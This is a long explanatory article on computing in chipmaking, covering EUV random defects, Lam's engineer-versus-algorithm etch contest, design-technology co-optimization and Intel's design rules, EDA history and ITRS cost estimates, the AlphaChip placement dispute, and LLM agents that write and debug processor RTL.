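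Simulation can also help explain a fault after engineers find it on a wafer. Semiconductor Engineering describes how Tokyo Electron found watermarks in a ring on cleaned wafers, with none at the centre or edge. The engineers suspected that the alcohol used for drying was absorbing water from the air, so they modelled how its droplets evaporate. Near the centre, the air was too dry to add much water. At the edge, the droplets evaporated too quickly to leave a mark. In between, they absorbed water and lasted long enough to react with the silicon. The engineers changed the airflow, and the watermarks disappeared.

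### Random defects in EUV printing

EUV also produces random defects, even when the mask, focus and dose are correct. If an area of resist absorbs N photons on average, the actual number typically varies by about √N. For an average of 14,000 photons of 193 nm light, that is 118 photons, or 0.8%. The same energy in EUV light is only 1,000 photons, so the variation is 32 photons, or 3.2%. Chance differences in the resist's chemistry add to this variation.

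De Bisschop shows outlines of the same EUV-printed memory pattern at several places on a wafer. With one resist, a contact hole was missing at one place. With a better resist, all the holes appeared, but their outlines varied by about as much as the model predicted for the whole allowed range of focus and dose. OPC cannot correct such failures because no one can predict where they will occur.

According to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024), large-scale production of logic chips requires fewer than 3 failures per 100 billion contacts. In a layer with a billion contacts, that rate would still spoil about 3% of the chips.

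Rates this low are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a process meets the limit, engineers would have to inspect about 100 billion contacts and find no failures. At 1,000 contacts per microscope image and one image a second, this would take more than three years.

Direct simulation has the same difficulty. Simulating 100 billion contacts at one second each would take 10,000 processor cores nearly four months, and the resist model might still be wrong. In 2015 De Bisschop considered these random effects only partly understood.

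Engineers can instead measure how much ordinary contacts vary and extrapolate to the rare failures. If the variation follows a bell curve, 3 failures per 100 billion corresponds to contacts about 6.5 standard deviations from the average. But if the real spread is 5% larger than the measured one, the failure rate is nearly eight times as high. The bell curve may also describe the variation poorly so far from the average.

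EUV's randomness makes calibration more work. Semiconductor Digest reports, from a measurement supplier's perspective, that engineers now also have to measure edge roughness and variation among nearby features.

### Virtual wafers

Engineers can also simulate a longer sequence of manufacturing steps with virtual fabrication software, which builds a three-dimensional model of a small part of a chip by depositing and etching each layer in turn. They use it to see how a small change in one step affects the structure many steps later.

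*Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024) compares laboratory tests with simulations for a single etch at Lam Research. Testing one recipe in the laboratory costs $1,000 and takes half a day, while simulating it costs 11 cents and takes 8 minutes. Lam also spent about $30,000 on 240,533 simulations to train a neural network that predicts a result in about a millisecond. Testing every combination of five values for each of four settings would require 625 recipes, which would cost $625,000 in the laboratory. Simulating them would cost about $70 and take three and a half days, even if they ran one after another.

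A simulation is useful only if its errors are small enough for the decision it informs. Lam used an etch simulator to compare engineers with search algorithms. A digital twin is a model that engineers keep matched to a particular machine or process with new measurements. Gottscho, then an adviser to Lam's chief executive, calls Lam's simulator a "cousin" of the real process, and argues that engineers can learn a lot from virtual worlds that do not predict real results precisely.

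### Lam's contest between engineers and algorithms

Kanarik and colleagues set players the task of etching a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. A player chose 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows. The simulator returned an image of the hole and six measurements, including its depth, its width at the top and how much it bulged. All six had to meet the target, and only about one random recipe in 33,000 achieved this.

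Players paid the laboratory price for each recipe, plus $1,000 for each batch. The players included three senior engineers with more than seven years of experience, three junior engineers with less than one year, and three people with no relevant experience. The engineers usually changed only one or two settings at a time. They progressed quickly at first, then struggled to meet all six requirements at once. For the same progress, junior engineers spent about twice as much as senior ones. The best senior engineer spent $105,000, and the algorithms had to beat that figure.

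The algorithms used Bayesian optimization, which fits a rough model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next recipe. The most successful one gave each untried recipe a score:

score = predicted distance from target − κ × uncertainty

The algorithm then tried the recipe with the lowest score. The number κ sets how much the algorithm favours unfamiliar recipes. Suppose κ is 1, recipe A has a predicted distance of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and recipe B has a predicted distance of 12 with an uncertainty of 4. Their scores are 10 − 1 = 9 and 12 − 4 = 8, so the algorithm tries B, even though A is predicted to be closer to the target.

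Lam ran three algorithms 100 times each, starting from 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 runs reached the target at a lower cost than the best engineer did. Lam stopped most of the others at $105,000 but let one continue, and it reached the target at $739,000. The algorithms had no prior knowledge of etching and tried too many unpromising recipes.

Lam then had the best engineer start and an algorithm finish, using the engineer's early results and a narrower range for each setting. About one random recipe in 370 within those ranges met the target, so narrowing the ranges alone improved the odds 90-fold. With a very early handover, the best of the three algorithms cost less than the engineer working alone in only 43% of runs. With a later handover, the median cost fell to $52,000, about half what the engineer had spent alone. An even later handover raised the cost again, because the engineer's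 fine-tuning used up experiments without helping the algorithm much.

The pricing put the algorithms at a disadvantage because they tested one recipe per batch, at $2,000 each, while an engineer's average batch of four cost $5,000, or $1,250 per recipe. The algorithms also did not use the images of the hole. On the other hand, Lam found the best handover point only after trying several, and a team working on a new process would have to guess it. Kanarik told *Silicon Semiconductor* that a fairly wide range of handover points still saved money (*A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, 2023).

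### What the contest could not test

Lam had adjusted the contest's simulator until it "qualitatively" reproduced real experiments. Kanarik had originally wanted to use real wafers, but Gottscho suggested a simulation to keep random variation from obscuring the results. The simulation also made the study affordable, since the 287 runs that failed to beat the engineer would have cost about $30 million on real wafers.

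Real machines drift over time, and wafers differ from one another. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that a recipe run today would probably not give exactly the same result as it did three years ago. Engineers also have to retune familiar etches for each new set of films or new machine. Kanarik expects data near the target to remain scarce, even if a company has stored many old results. An algorithm that works well in a stable simulator may need more experiments in a laboratory, where it is harder to distinguish a better recipe from a lucky result.

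Lam has since used the approach on real wafers. In 2023 Kanarik reported good results but said its use was still in its "infant stages". She later told Semiconductor Engineering that the company was applying it to real processes. She didn't say in either interview how many experiments it had saved. She also estimated that halving the cost would roughly halve the time. The time saved could be smaller if a batch of one recipe takes nearly as long as a batch of four, because the algorithm would then need more rounds.

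### Active learning and calibration wafers

Lam's approach saves wafers by choosing better experiments. Active learning applies a similar idea to calibration by choosing the data that should improve a model most. Synopsys uses it to train surrogates for its TCAD simulator. The software trains several networks on the same simulations and looks for settings where their predictions disagree. If three networks predict a switching voltage of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.30 volts for one transistor but 0.25, 0.35 and 0.42 for another, the software simulates the second one next.

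Synopsys claims that this method needs up to 50% fewer simulation runs than random sampling for similar accuracy. If the software needs 500 half-hour simulations instead of 1,000, it saves 250 hours of computing but no wafers. Synopsys also claims that networks that estimate their own uncertainty reduce the number of runs by 15% for its device simulator and 70% for its simulator of etching and deposition. Synopsys does not report a number of wafers saved.

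Faster calibration could still save wafers indirectly. Synopsys points out that process engineers can't wait for a slow calibration. If fitting the model takes six weeks, they may have to start the next test batch without it. Synopsys says its software, with the extra computing power it sells for the purpose, can complete a calibration within days of receiving new measurements. Engineers could then use the updated model to choose the next wafers.

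### When calibration pays for itself

Whether a model saves wafers overall depends on how often engineers can use it before they have to calibrate it again:

wafers saved = uses × wafers saved per use − calibration wafers

If calibration takes 20 wafers and each use of the model saves half a wafer, the model has to be used 40 times to save as many wafers as calibration took. An OPC model for a settled process easily passes this point, since it corrects billions of edges on every new product, more than engineers could ever test physically.

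Simulation saves less when a process is still under development, because each new resist, film or etch can make the old calibration unreliable before engineers have used it enough to justify the work of calibrating. Simulation can still rule out poor designs and help engineers choose better test wafers, but calibration offsets part of the saving. For an entirely new material, engineers may need the first wafers to find out which effects the model has to include.

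## Designing layouts and processes together

A calibrated model predicts best for patterns like those engineers have already measured. Chipmakers can therefore get better predictions from the same model by restricting the patterns that designers may draw. They do this through design rules, such as a minimum line width or a minimum gap between lines, and software checks every layout against these rules.

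Design-technology co-optimization (DTCO) means choosing the design rules, circuit layouts and manufacturing process together. *Simplify to Survive Prescriptive Layouts* traces the need for it to the 90 nm node. Chipmakers had reached 193 nm, the last in a series of shorter wavelengths of light, and further gains in resolution came from separate inventions. The paper proposes building circuits from layout templates.

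### Why some legal layouts did not print

By the 45 nm node, passing the rule check no longer guaranteed that the fab could make a layout. Tela Innovations (2009), which sold regular, gridded layouts, warned that 45 nm structures could pass the check, receive OPC and still fail on the wafer, for example because neighbouring shapes merged and caused a short circuit.

OPC could not repair every such layout, because it moves the edges of lines but does not change their pitch, which causes some of the faults. Lines at a pitch of 160 nm can be printed with 193 nm light and a numerical aperture of 0.93. If the light is suitably tilted, two beams enter the lens at angles whose sines are +0.60 and −0.60, and this symmetry keeps the lines sharp when the focus drifts.

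Now suppose a designer adds lines with a pitch of 240 nm to the same mask. Their beams lie closer together. The same light sends them through the lens at +0.60 and −0.20, so a change of focus shifts the image sideways. Light tilted the opposite way shifts the image in the other direction, and the lines blur. Moving the edges of the lines on the mask changes the strength of the beams but not their angles, and the gaps between the lines may be too narrow for assist features.

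A rule that forbids such pitches has to do more than set a minimum gap. It might allow gaps of either exactly 80 nm or more than 250 nm, with exceptions for corners, line ends and wide lines. Semiconductor Digest reports that the number of physical design rules grew up to tenfold between the 180 and 65 nm nodes, and that many contradicted one another. Chipmakers also recommended optional rules without telling designers how much following them would improve yield.

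Simulation helped engineers write design rules. *System and method for design rule creation and selection* (Lukanc, Babcock and colleagues, 2007), a patent assigned to the chipmaker AMD, describes generating many versions of a layout with different dimensions and simulating how each would print. Design & Reuse's *Heavy rules hold back 90-nm yield* quotes an engineer at Texas Instruments who argued for giving designers the models themselves. The article notes that some effects, such as uneven polishing of the wafer, are easier to model than to express as rules.

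### Intel's rule counts

Intel eventually simplified its layouts. Singh shows how its rules changed, using slides by his colleague Clair Webb. In the slides, "poly" means polysilicon, the usual gate material at the time, which could also be used for short wires.

| Node | Change from the node before | What the slide counts | Layout of the gate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | +47% | "Poly rules" | Transistors in one direction, except in memory cells |
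| 65 nm | +65% | "Rules" | All transistors in one direction, but wiring in two |
| 45 nm | −37% | "Rules" | One direction, one pitch |

The last two figures could refer to the gate layer or to the whole process. *Intel design for manufacturing and evolution of design rules* (Webb, 2008) uses the gate layer to show how the rules changed, so all three figures probably count gate rules. In that case, every 100 rules at 130 nm became 147 at 90 nm, 243 at 65 nm and 153 at 45 nm. The simplification at 45 nm would have removed about as many rules as Intel had added at 65 nm, but left about 50% more than at 130 nm.

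At 130 nm, Intel mainly scaled down its earlier design rules and did little layout modelling. Modelling and layout studies took more effort at 90 nm. At 65 nm, the gate layer still had several line widths and pitches, and corners in its wiring affected nearby transistors. Memory cells had simpler layouts, and Webb asked whether all logic circuits could use the same kind.

Restricting lines to a single direction and pitch greatly reduces the number of arrangements a model has to predict. Suppose five neighbouring lines affect one another, and designers can choose among three widths for each line and three sizes for each of the four gaps. There are then 3⁹, or 19,683, possible arrangements. With one line width and one gap size, there is only one arrangement, except where lines end. Engineers can measure that arrangement thoroughly and choose a light source to suit it.

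In exchange, designers had fewer gate lengths to choose from and could no longer use the gate layer to carry signals sideways. Tom Quan of TSMC described the same trade-off in Semiconductor Engineering's *Restrictive Design Rules Take Two*, saying that restrictive rules "increase your predictability" but leave the layout designer with less freedom.

To make up for part of this loss, Intel changed the process by adding trench contacts, which are metal-filled slots that could also carry signals over short distances. *Intel pushes lithography limits, co-optimizes design/layout/process at 45nm* (James, 2008) describes what the reverse-engineering company Chipworks found in one of the chips. Columns of parallel gate strips ran beside columns of trench contacts. Where the circuit needed a transistor, breaks in the strip separated its gate from the rest, and elsewhere the strip remained as a dummy.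 The trenches could connect gates to neighbouring transistors without using the first wiring layer, which let Intel pack the logic more tightly. The wires in that layer still ran in both directions.

Intel says the 45 nm rules had no significant effect on density, but Singh's slides do not compare logic circuits with and without them. The slides show that Intel's memory cell shrank by 39% between the 65 and 45 nm nodes, from 0.570 to 0.346 µm², which is less than the 50% of Intel's long-term trend. This shortfall is weak evidence about the new rules because memory cells already had a simple layout.

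A 2012 presentation at the chip-design conference ISQED argued the opposite. It promoted a 28 nm process that still allowed gate lines in two directions, and claimed chips 10–20% smaller than those from a competing type of 28 nm process. The two processes also formed their metal gates at different stages of manufacture, so layout freedom may explain only part of the difference.

Simpler layouts did not keep the number of rules down for long. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Design Rule Complexity Rising*, rule counts rose sharply across the industry after 28 nm, when chipmakers introduced FinFETs and multiple patterning. Subramani Kengeri of GlobalFoundries was more concerned about how the rules depended on one another. Fixing one violation may cause another elsewhere.

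### The DTCO loop

A rule that wastes space in one cell may save space in another, so chipmakers need to evaluate it on a larger circuit. Engineers first propose gate and wire pitches, a transistor structure and a set of rules. They simulate the transistor with TCAD and fit a compact model, a set of fast formulas for its electrical behaviour. They then draw trial standard cells, simulate how they would print, and calculate each cell's delay and power.

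Next, software places the cells and connects them to form a test block, such as a small processor core. The engineers compare the block's power, speed and area with those of other proposals. Then they revise the process or the cells and repeat the calculation.

All these steps can run on a computer before the process exists. Four cell heights, three gate pitches and five sets of rules make 60 combinations. If each takes a day to evaluate and ten can run at once, the team can compare them all in six days, far less time than a single test batch takes.

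The models still depend on wafers. Singh's diagram of how Intel defined its rules includes a pitch target based on density and an OPC model extrapolated from earlier work. It also includes resist evaluation, test masks, a modified older test chip, a new test chip and evaluation of actual products. James reports that Intel used a test chip at 45 nm to confirm its simulations of lithography and manufacturability. Yield and random variation among transistors also have to be measured on silicon.

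Intel also sped up this physical feedback. In a chart covering the 90 to 32 nm nodes, Singh reports a 1.7-fold improvement in "information turns", meaning that the process and design teams got information faster. He does not say how much of the improvement came from computing.

TSMC's *What is DTCO?* describes process and design researchers working together from the first day of defining a node. Some of their ideas are too ambitious for the available technology, and others look promising but turn out not to be useful. The teams repeatedly adjust the rest to find the best design that TSMC can make in volume with high yield. This collaboration can eliminate poor ideas before they use up wafers, but designers must spend time on a process long before they can use it for a product. TSMC does not estimate how many wafers this saves.

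### A smaller cell without finer printing

Standard cells sit in rows, and engineers measure a cell's height in wiring tracks, each one wire pitch high. Its width is a number of gate pitches:

cell area = (gate pitches × gate pitch) × (tracks × wire pitch)

At a gate pitch of 57 nm and a wire pitch of 40 nm, a cell three gate pitches wide and 7.5 tracks tall measures 171 by 300 nm, or 51,300 nm². Reducing its height to 6 tracks shrinks it to 171 by 240 nm, or 41,040 nm², which is 20% smaller, and the scanner doesn't have to print finer features. To save as much area by finer printing alone, the chipmaker would have to reduce both pitches by about 11%.

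A shorter cell has less room for fins. If a transistor has two fins instead of three, each fin must carry 50% more current to give the same total. In its 16 nm process, TSMC placed all fins on one grid that covered the whole chip. At 7 nm it allowed local grids, which reduced unwanted resistance and capacitance, so transistors needed fewer fins for the desired performance. *TSMC's Innovations in Physical Design for Semiconductor Scaling* (Nenni, 2025) reports that the number fell from three or four at 16 nm to two at 7 nm.

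Wiring can also use up part of the saving. Suppose the taller cells fill 80% of a block, but the shorter ones fill only 70% because the wires between them need more room. The block then shrinks by about 9% instead of 20%. Engineers would miss this if they compared only the cells, so the loop includes placement and routing.

Chipmakers also cannot keep removing tracks indefinitely. Cadence, a supplier of chip-design software, calls removing a track a "one-time gain". But other sources of density are running out too. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* says that gate pitch is barely shrinking, while chipmakers can still reduce cell height through DTCO.

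### How much of the gain comes from DTCO

Shin Jong-shin, a vice president in Samsung's contract-manufacturing business, said that DTCO provided about 10% of "overall performance improvement" at 7 nm and that he expected it to provide 50% at 3 nm and below. Sohail relays these figures from the news outlet The Elec in *Samsung Electronics VP Says ‘Process Miniaturization Alone Can Only Lead To Improvements*.

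These figures refer to performance rather than density, and the report doesn't explain how they were calculated. They are also hard to reconcile with Shin's other numbers. He said miniaturization alone now brings improvements of 10–15%, and a new node improves performance by about 15%. If both numbers measure the same thing, DTCO accounts for at most a third of a new node's gain.

Engineers can calculate how much smaller pitches increase density and attribute the rest of the gain to DTCO. Suppose density rises 1.6-fold, with smaller pitches contributing a factor of 1.28 and DTCO contributing a factor of 1.25 through fewer tracks. If engineers count the pitches first, pitches account for 28 of the 60 percentage points, leaving 32 points, or 53%, for DTCO. If they count the tracks first, DTCO gets 25 points, or 42%. Using logarithms gives DTCO 47% regardless of order. In a real process, the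 remainder also includes physical changes such as new transistor structures and contacts, so it does not measure computing's contribution.

TSMC says that design-technology co-optimization (DTCO) helped its 7 nm process achieve over 1.6 times the logic density of its 10 nm process, but it does not say how much of that gain came from DTCO. In *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, TSMC promises that its coming A14 process will have over 20% more logic density than N2, its 2 nm process. It cites its experience with DTCO, but again does not say how much DTCO contributes.

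One example isolates the effect of DTCO better, though it measures speed rather than density. In *Design Technology Co-Optimization for TSMC's N3HPC Process*, SemiWiki contributor chipguy reports that a set of DTCO projects made a sample Arm processor block 12% faster. Results for other products may differ. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* warns that foundries calculate their published gains from test chips and reference blocks they define themselves.

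### Backside power and stacked transistors

Most chips have their power and signal wires on the same side of the transistors. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the other side of the wafer. If those wires take up the equivalent of one track in a six-track cell, moving them could make the cell up to 17% shorter.

According to SemiWiki, TSMC's Dr. Mii gave backside power as an example of DTCO that reduces power use and increases density. The VLSI Symposium (2023) programme shows a chip that Intel made with its own version, PowerVia. Samsung planned to start mass production of a 2 nm process with backside power in 2027, according to TechPowerUp. Simulation can estimate how much backside power reduces area and voltage loss, but chipmakers still have to learn to thin the wafer and connect to the transistors from the back.

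Chipmakers are also developing stacked transistors, which place the two types of transistor in a logic circuit one above the other. Mii expected them to be 1.5 to 2 times as dense as nanosheet transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin horizontal sheets of silicon. Stacking can halve the area the transistors occupy, but contacts and wires also need room, so the whole circuit may shrink by less.

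### From chips to whole systems

Some of the same companies now optimize several chips together. In system-technology co-optimization, engineers choose how to divide a system among chips, which process to use for each and how to connect them. Shin expects Samsung's DTCO work to expand in this direction, and Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic Scaling* includes it among imec's topics for future logic. According to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC chairman Mark Liu told a 2021 conference that the industry should measure benefits for whole systems as well as for transistors and chips.

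On-chip memory has large cells that make high capacity difficult, and Samsung is using design-technology co-optimization (DTCO) to improve them (Kim, 2026, *SamsungElectronics Hosts SAFE Forum… Unveils AI Foundry Technology Roadmap*). Another option is to put the memory on a separate chip.

Suppose memory and logic each fill half of a chip that costs $100 to make. On a new process, the logic takes up half as much area, the memory stays the same size, and each unit of area costs 1.5 times as much. Making the whole chip on the new process would cost (50 + 25) × 1.5, or $112.50. Moving only the logic would cost 50 + 25 × 1.5, or $87.50. Splitting the chip is cheaper than making it all on the new process if joining the two parts costs less than $25.

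The division also affects speed, because data must travel between the chips. All About Industries' *Why TSMC is not only relying on transistor size* reports that data transmission is increasingly replacing computation as the bottleneck, so TSMC combines its newest logic processes with ways of stacking and packaging chips together.

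## Software that designs chips

Once a chipmaker has settled its design rules and standard cells, engineers arrange millions of those cells into a working chip. They do this with electronic design automation (EDA), software for designing, laying out and checking circuits. Since the 1970s, engineers have automated one design task after another, and each time a different task has become the bottleneck.

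### From drafting to circuit simulation

In the early 1970s, engineers drew layouts by hand at a large scale, and technicians cut the shapes for each layer out of plastic film. Computers first replaced the drafting and cutting. An operator traced the drawing into a computer, which stored the polygons, copied repeated cells and controlled the machine that made the masks. Other programs then checked widths and gaps that people had checked by eye. These changes allowed larger layouts, which made it harder to know whether a circuit would work before anyone made it.

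Engineers had tested circuits by wiring up separate transistors on a board, but transistors on a chip behave differently. SPICE, which the University of California at Berkeley released in the early 1970s, replaced many of these boards with a calculation. It relies on the rule that the currents flowing into any point of a circuit must equal the currents flowing out. For a 5-volt supply that feeds a diode through a 1,000-ohm resistor, the voltage v across the diode must satisfy:

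(5 − v) / 1,000 = I₀ (e^(v/0.026) − 1)

Here I₀ is a property of the diode. Simple algebra can't solve the equation for v, so the program guesses a value, replaces the diode's curve with a straight line at that point, solves the easier equation and repeats. A large circuit has thousands of such equations, and the program must solve them all again at every moment it simulates. Engineers therefore keep SPICE for critical blocks and use faster, less exact simulators for larger ones, according to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design* (2011). SPICE also needs a finished circuit, and people were still drawing those gate by gate.

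### Logic synthesis

Logic synthesis replaced much of that drawing. The designer writes register-transfer level (RTL) code, a text description of what each storage element should hold after the next clock tick. A synthesis program turns the code into gates and simplifies them. For example, (a AND b) OR (a AND c) takes three gates, while a AND (b OR c) takes two and always gives the same result. The program applies many such rules, then picks standard cells that are small enough and fast enough.

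The ITRS dates this way of working to 1990. The program chose the gates before anyone knew how far apart they would be, so a long wire could make the finished circuit too slow. The designer then had to change the code and start again. Layout was the next bottleneck.

### Placement as an optimization problem

Placement programs decide where each cell goes, and routing programs then find paths for the wires. Engineers used to do both by hand.

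Suppose three cells, A, B and C, must fill three slots in a row, with a fixed pin just to the left of the first slot. Three wires join A to B, and two wires join C to the pin. The aim is to minimize the total wire length, measured in slots. In the order A, B, C, the wires between A and B add up to 3 × 1 and those from C to the pin add up to 2 × 3, for a total of 9. The order C, A, B has a total of 5, the lowest possible.

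A program that only swaps neighbours and accepts only improvements would never find it. Swapping A and B leaves the cost at 9, and swapping B and C raises it to 10. Yet from A, C, B, one more swap leads to the best order. Simulated annealing escapes such traps by sometimes accepting a worse arrangement, with this probability:

probability = e^(−increase in cost / temperature)

The program accepts an increase of 1 about 37% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only about 0.005% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. It starts at a high temperature so that it can explore, then cools gradually until it settles.

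Three cells can be arranged in only six orders, but 20 cells can be arranged in 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 77 years to try them all. Real programs also have to avoid crowding the wires and make sure signals arrive on time. Many modern programs move all the cells at once. RePlAce, for example, treats cells as electric charges that push one another apart.

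Automatic layout let small teams produce large circuits quickly, which left them with much more to check.

### Formal verification

Engineers mostly check a design by simulating test cases, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers has 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. Formal verification instead uses logic to prove that a circuit behaves correctly for every input. To compare a circuit before and after synthesis, a program combines the two versions into one circuit that outputs 1 whenever their results differ, then searches for an input that produces a 1. If it proves that none exists, the versions are equivalent, and engineers don't have to rerun all their simulations.

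The proof covers only what engineers specify. If the original RTL code contains a mistake, a perfect translation will contain it too. Engineers can write more properties for the program to prove, but large designs have too many possible states for it to prove everything. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Design* (2009) describes verification as a bottleneck that had reached "crisis proportions".

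### A $15.7 million chip or a $1,800 million chip

The same edition tries to put a value on design automation. It estimates that the hardware of a reference chip for portable devices cost $15.7 million to design in 2009, and would have cost around $1,800 million without the advances made between 1993 and 2007. The reference chip is a model with 31.6 million logic gates, and its cost follows from a simple formula:

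design cost = gates × cost per designer-year / gates per designer-year

At 1.2 million gates per designer-year, the chip takes about 26 designer-years. The total then implies about $600,000 per designer-year, including overheads and software.

The productivity figures come from the research firm Gartner/Dataquest, which ITRS asked to measure designers' output and estimate the effect of each advance:

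| Year | Advance | Gates per designer-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Placement and routing by the design team | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who can take a block from RTL to layout | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Synthesis and layout in one set of tools | 91,000 |
| 2003 | Combined simulation and formal verification | 125,000 |
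| 2005 | Modelling above RTL | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical cores | 1,200,000 |

Of the 300-fold rise in productivity, a factor of about 37 comes from reusing blocks and repeating cores, and the remaining factor of 8 comes from better tools and broader engineering roles. Much of the gain therefore came from designing fewer new circuits per chip, although software made that reuse practical.

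To get the higher cost, ITRS keeps the chip the same and lowers the productivity. The answer depends heavily on how far it lowers it. ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001) made a similar comparison, and the three editions imply different baselines:

| Edition | Estimated cost | Cost without the advances | Ratio | Implied gates per designer-year without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $15 million | $342 million | 23 | 4,000 |
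| 2009 | $15.7 million | $1,800 million | 115 | 10,500 |
| 2011 | $25.7 million | $7,708 million | 300 | 4,000 |

The higher cost more than quadrupled between 2009 and 2011, mostly because the baseline changed. The reference chip's gate count rose only 55% over the same period.

The inputs are uncertain too. A Japanese estimate for 1999 put productivity for new logic at 360,000 gates per designer-year, about six times Gartner/Dataquest's figure. *DAC 2011* (2011), by the market research firm Semico, reports that several people at a design conference said the well-known ITRS cost slide came from one company and a single design. That is hearsay, but Semico also points out that few companies will share such data.

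Even with perfect data, the difference of nearly $1,800 million would not be money saved, because nobody would have built the chip at that price. The design would have taken about 3,000 designer-years and, if the company sold 10 million chips, added $180 to the cost of each, compared with $1.57 at the lower figure. The company would instead have made a simpler chip, reused an older one or put more of the product's functions into software. ITRS says that without better tools, designs would become prohibitively expensive or have "less valuable content". The model shows that design software made such chips affordable, but it greatly overstates the labour companies would otherwise have paid for.

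### The gap that designers worked around

In the 1990s many people expected design to hold the industry back. The National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997) describes a "design productivity crisis", in which chip complexity grew by roughly 60% a year and designers' productivity by about 20%. At those rates, a team that filled every chip with new logic would have to grow 18-fold in a decade.

Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, recalls a similar warning from SEMATECH in 1997, with growth rates of 40% and 20%. He says the industry never felt the effects. One reason is that designers didn't fill their chips with new logic. Electronic Design's *Think Small* reports that a 90 nm chip could hold about 100 million gates, while most designs used about 10 million at most. ITRS adds that designers filled silicon with memory and multiple cores, which needed additional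 software to provide new functions. By 2009 its reference chip needed $29.6 million of software design, nearly twice the cost of the hardware.

Teams still grew with each generation, according to Electronic Design, and ITRS mentions "soaring verification team sizes". In ITRS's own model, the hardware work for the reference chip rose from about 26 designer-years in 2009 to 41 in 2011, because the chip gained gates while productivity stayed the same. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* cites estimates that development cost almost triples from the 7 nm node to the 5 nm node, and says there are too few engineers to meet demand. Automation kept staffing from rising to impossible levels, but companies used much of the gain to attempt larger designs.

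They also used far more computing. Stettler and Krishnapura report that Intel's computing capacity for chip design grew 46-fold from 2004 to about 2015, or about 42% a year, to roughly 130,000 servers. Over the same period, the number of transistors in the processors they compare rose 9-fold, from 150 million to 1.35 billion, so computing capacity per transistor rose about 5-fold. The comparison is rough, because Intel designed many products and the computing total may include process simulation.

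Intel's own chips made this growth cheaper. In the early 2000s, chipmakers ran design software mainly on expensive Unix machines. The Next Platform describes how Intel helped software suppliers move their programs to Linux on Intel-type processors, which greatly reduced the cost of design computing. Chips were therefore directly helping to design new chips. Stettler and Krishnapura do not report whether the extra servers reduced the number of engineers.

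### AlphaChip and its baselines

In June 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that machine learning could place a chip's macros, which are large blocks such as memories. They claimed that in under six hours their method produced layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human experts. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

The program uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. It places macros one at a time on a grid, and another program then places the smaller cells. The network receives a reward that is higher when this cost is lower:

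cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Each term is a scaled score. The formula is a quick substitute, or proxy, for the speed, power and area of the finished layout, which take much longer to calculate. Google engineers recommended to outside testers the weights shown here. Google hoped that a network trained on earlier chips would place the components of new ones better and faster.

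The dispute is over whether older methods do as well. In 2022 another group at Google claimed that well-implemented simulated annealing beat the published method. In the late-2025 revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues describe the exchange that followed. In their own first tests, annealing also did better. Google's researchers replied that those tests had skipped the training on earlier chips, used too little computing, possibly stopped before the network had finished learning, and relied on older 45 and 12 nm technologies. They also objected that the critics' study had not been peer reviewed.

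Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work with Google's own pre-trained network, more computing, twice the suggested number of training rounds and 7 nm test designs. Annealing achieved the lowest proxy cost in six of nine cases, and AlphaChip, with or without pre-training, in the other three. Pre-trained AlphaChip did better than annealing on total timing shortfall, the sum of the delays by which signals arrive late, in six of the nine. The results for one processor design in 45 nm technology show how much the measures can disagree:

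| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length | Total timing shortfall | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 896 CPU-hours |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 868 ns | 0.31 CPU-hours |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 2.64 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns | Under 12 hours of work |

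Lower is better in every column. The human layout has the worst proxy cost and the best timing, so a program that achieves a lower proxy cost may still produce a worse chip. In these tests, Cadence's tool produced the shortest wires in nearly every case.

Cheng and Kahng helped develop RePlAce, so they are not neutral. But they published their scripts and test designs, and they report that Google's data and code were still not fully available in November 2025. The public tests do not settle how AlphaChip performs on Google's private designs. Google says it has used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of its AI processors, which shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have done worse. AlphaChip can also save only a limited amount of labour, because human experts needed less than 12 hours for each test layout.

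Commercial suppliers more commonly use machine learning to choose settings for existing design programs. Synopsys introduced such a product, DSO.ai, in 2020 and told The Next Platform in 2023 that the product had contributed to 100 production designs. That figure measures adoption, not how the designs compare with what engineers would have achieved without DSO.ai.

### Agents that write circuits

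Language models can now write RTL code, run the design programs and revise the code when a test fails. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes an agent that produced two simple processors with human guidance, especially in debugging and synthesis. Allam, Mansour and Shalan (2025), in *ASIC-Agent*, divide the work among several agents and report that their system automates a broad range of design tasks, on a benchmark they created.

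In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe how their company, Verkor, gave an agent a 219-word specification for a small processor, along with manuals and a reference simulator. In 12 hours, without human help, the agent produced several complete layouts. It wrote the code and tests, compared the processor's behaviour with the simulator's, and used timing reports from the layout program to revise the design. When the processor wrote to the wrong register in one test, the agent traced the fault to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump, and proposed a fix.

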